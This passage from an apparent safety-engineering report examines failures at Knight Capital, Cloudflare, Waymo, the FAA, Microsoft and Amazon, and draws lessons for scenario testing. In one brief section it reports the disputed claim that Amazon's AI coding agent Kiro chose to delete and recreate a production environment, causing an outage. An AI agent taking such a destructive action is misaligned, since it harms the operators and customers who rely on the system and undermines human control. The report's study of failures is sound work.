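The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning. Together, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have acted in about 40 seconds, whereas a person who took five minutes to respond would have let the position reach about $740 million.

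Knight's staff made things worse by going back to the previous version of the software, which they assumed was safe. Nobody had written down when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router kept trading while they looked for the fault. Knight also had no control to stop the router's orders. Trying to complete a single scenario sentence would have exposed this gap: *If the router keeps sending orders after the customer's order is full, the firm's position grows until … blocks the next order.*

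When Knight reviewed its controls, its compliance staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, after a weekend exercise, one trading desk had used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

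Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule already required automatic limits like those the EU later required of algorithmic trading firms, but it did not prevent the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court tested them.

### Cloudflare: a limit with a dangerous response

Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

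Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a bot. The model needs a list of *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Software rebuilds this list every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the list then also returned entries from a second set of tables, so the list filled up with duplicates. The receiving software had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. When a longer list arrived, the software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which does not quite fit, since 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200.)

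The limit was reasonable because it stopped the detector from using too much memory. The mistake was letting the software fail when the new list exceeded that limit. It could have rejected the list and kept the previous one, which was only minutes old. The equivalent at the town reservoir would be a pump controller that shuts down because the forecast file has too many rows.

The bad file that crashed one version of Cloudflare's software caused a silent failure in an older version, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set the software to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

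Diagnosis took longer than the repair. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so each new list could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, but the team did not focus on restoring an older list until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new lists, and by 14:30 a good list had restored most traffic. A backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and engineers took until 17:06 to restart the remaining services that the failure had left in a bad state.

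ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw server errors begin at about 11:30, when requests reached the bot detector. This supports Cloudflare's timeline, but ThousandEyes relied on Cloudflare's own review for the underlying cause.

The analysis left out the scenario in which the feature list is longer than the software can hold. In that case, the software should keep the last good list, alert an engineer and continue to carry traffic. Engineers could have tested this by giving one test machine a list of 201 features.

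Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from customers, and to add more switches that disable a feature across the whole network. Bots change their tactics quickly, so it has good reason to distribute the lists fast. But trying each list on a few machines first would delay it by only minutes, and would probably have confined this failure to those machines.

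### Waymo: a fallback for one car at a time

Waymo operates driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross and wait for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

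The most precise timeline comes from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled them for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and cars sat at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

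Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars had mostly read the signals correctly and crossed more than 7,000 dark ones that day, but they lacked information about the whole city. Each car requested help as if its uncertainty were an isolated case, although the same power cut had prompted all the others to request help too.

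Waymo staff told a city hearing that the company has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A rough calculation with some invented figures illustrates how suddenly this fallback can fail. Suppose that all 70 are on duty, a check takes one minute, and all 829 cars are out at once. If each car needs a check after every 15 minutes of driving, about 52 requests arrive each minute and few cars wait long. If a blackout shortens the interval to five minutes, the assistants can still answer only 70 requests a minute, which keeps 350 cars moving and leaves the other 479 stopped in the road.

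The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same surge had overwhelmed another fallback, Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

The failure ended because Waymo's managers took the fleet off the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Hürriyet Daily News that they should have done so as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In Waymo's defence, its staff told the hearing that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. Either way, the managers had no agreed threshold for stopping. The scenario they needed was: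 *If one event makes every car in a district ask for help, cars wait in the road for up to … minutes, and we suspend the service when the queue reaches ….*

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in fallback requests about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue by removing some checks, and whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants used to tell a car not to cross. Neither the company's statement nor its filing gives that figure.

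A stalled fleet can also be hard to restart. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

### The outages of November 2026

Almost a year later, on 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours. This much larger disruption looked at first like the event Gartner had forecast. Three days earlier, the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its regional centres for high-altitude traffic. Within an hour of the stoppage starting, people on television and social media were blaming SMART. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a page that tracked the claims, noted that the timing was the only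 evidence for them.

The evidence suggests that the SMART AI system did not cause the nationwide ground stop. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that SMART only makes recommendations and has no connection to the systems controllers use to follow aircraft. On 1 December, the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the cause was a badly installed router (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). He said technicians in Arkansas had tried and failed to install the router in October. They tried again on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. The router then flooded the network with messages, and radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 centres.

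The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves AI. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's explanation as the preliminary root cause, so details may change.

A day before the ground stop, Microsoft's e-mail service had a runaway failure that also did not involve AI. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden software defect, exposed when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. More than 80% of the servers in the affected group eventually stopped responding, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster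 Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

AI may have had an indirect role in some of that month's other outages. AI models had recently found thousands of security flaws in software, and companies were hurrying to fix them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the outages to patching on a much larger scale than before. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some failures to patches that went wrong. Tangermann (2026) likewise describes hurried updates that overwhelmed old systems, but a reader who saw only the headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, would count these as AI failures.

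As of early December 2026, no official public account attributes a national infrastructure shutdown to a misbehaving AI component. AI can still affect an operator indirectly. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in a pump controller's software can leave the operator with an urgent patch and no time to test it. No component's file would mention that AI system, because it is not part of the water works.

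### An AI fault or a configuration fault?

A smaller outage at Amazon's cloud business shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. In December 2025 a tool that reports customers' cloud costs went down in one region, reportedly for 13 hours. According to Reuters, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

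Public databases do not settle the dispute. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both accounts. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts the event as an AI incident. Its machine-written summary calls the changes "unauthorized", but the newspaper reported that the engineers had allowed them.

We can make the question more precise by asking whether the failure would still have happened if something simpler had replaced the AI.

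| Incident | Replacement | Would it still have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A fixed set of rules that reads the same oversized file | Yes, if the software still crashed at the limit |
| Waymo | Human drivers | Not in this way, because drivers do not wait for remote confirmation |
| Amazon | An engineer with the same permissions | Possibly, but only if the engineer also chose to delete the environment |

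The Amazon case shows that both sides can be partly right. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible and, according to the newspaper, the agent chose to do it. A worst-case scenario has to cover both the behaviour and the limits that should have contained it, so an operator can write one without first deciding which was at fault. The distinction matters more when choosing a fix, because tighter permissions would also protect against a careless engineer, whereas retraining the agent would not.

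Cloudflare's outage would count as a failure of an AI component here because our definition includes the software around the model, even though nothing was wrong with the model's learning. A survey that counted only bad predictions would leave it out. Researchers using these different definitions could report very different numbers of AI incidents from the same events.

### Who publishes, and what they leave out

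The public knows most about failures that a regulator investigated or a company chose to explain. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon has an internal report on the outage that has never become public.

At a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. At that conference the company claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential, but it released the number three weeks later in reply to a judge's questions. At the city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote worker. An engineer at another company would need that ratio to decide how many remote workers a similar fallback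 needs.

Figures can also change as others repeat them. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but the filing lists 1,593 stops by 829 cars, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

Hindsight also distorts the reports. The 97 e-mails Knight's systems sent before the market opened were automatic messages of a type that staff generally did not read, yet they look like an unmistakable warning to a reader who knows about the loss that followed. The SEC is right that monitoring these e-mails could have prevented the loss, but a rule to investigate every automatic message might have produced more false alarms than staff could handle.

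A fairer test is whether a general question, asked without knowledge of the outcome, would have led to the same gap. Knight's missing limit passes this test. Someone could have asked "What if the router doesn't stop?" without knowing about the eighth server, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. At Cloudflare, someone had chosen the limit of 200, so the obvious next question was what would happen at 201. The Waymo case is less clear because its checks had worked in smaller outages, but San Francisco is prone to earthquakes, and analysts could have imagined a widespread loss of power there.

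### Causes that the usual tests leave out

None of these failures began with a drifting sensor or a wrong forecast, although much of the effort in fault-injection experiments goes into those problems and Gogia's questions also start from them.

| Failure | What set it off | A test that would have missed it | A question that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | An incomplete installation revived old code | Running the new program on a correct server | What if a command continues for too long? |
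| Cloudflare | A permissions change lengthened an input file | Altering the values in a file of normal length | What if there is more of this than usual? |
| Waymo | One power cut made many cars ask for help | Driving one car through a dark intersection | What if requests arrive faster than staff can answer? |
| Microsoft | Three ordinary conditions exposed a hidden defect | Creating each condition separately | What if these happen together? |

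The paper methods do fairly well in this comparison. The question about Knight is one of the four that analysts using STPA ask about every command, "more" is a HAZOP guide word, and Jaffe and Leveson wrote about overload in 1989. An analyst using FMEA might have had trouble with Knight, because a list of the parts in use would probably leave out a function that nobody had used for nine years. Experiments do worse, because testers usually inject false values into a system that is otherwise installed correctly and working at its normal scale.

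Drift can cause harm without appearing in public incident reports. If a technician finds a level sensor reading 30 cm low and cleans it, there is no outage and nobody writes a report. Even an overflow may be recorded as a broken sensor, with no mention of the AI component that kept pumping. Public incident reports over-represent sudden failures that many customers notice, and companies whose customers expect an explanation. They are therefore a good source of extra scenarios but a poor guide to how often each cause occurs.

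The extra tests need not cost much. The town's water company could install an update on only one of two pump controllers, practise restoring the previous version, and send the scheduler a forecast file twice the normal length. It could also test its fallback when one event affects every site at once. Suppose the company has 20 reservoirs and a power cut sets off an alarm at each. If the single operator on duty needs ten minutes per site, the last site waits 200 minutes for a response, five times the 40 minutes its alarm level allows for.
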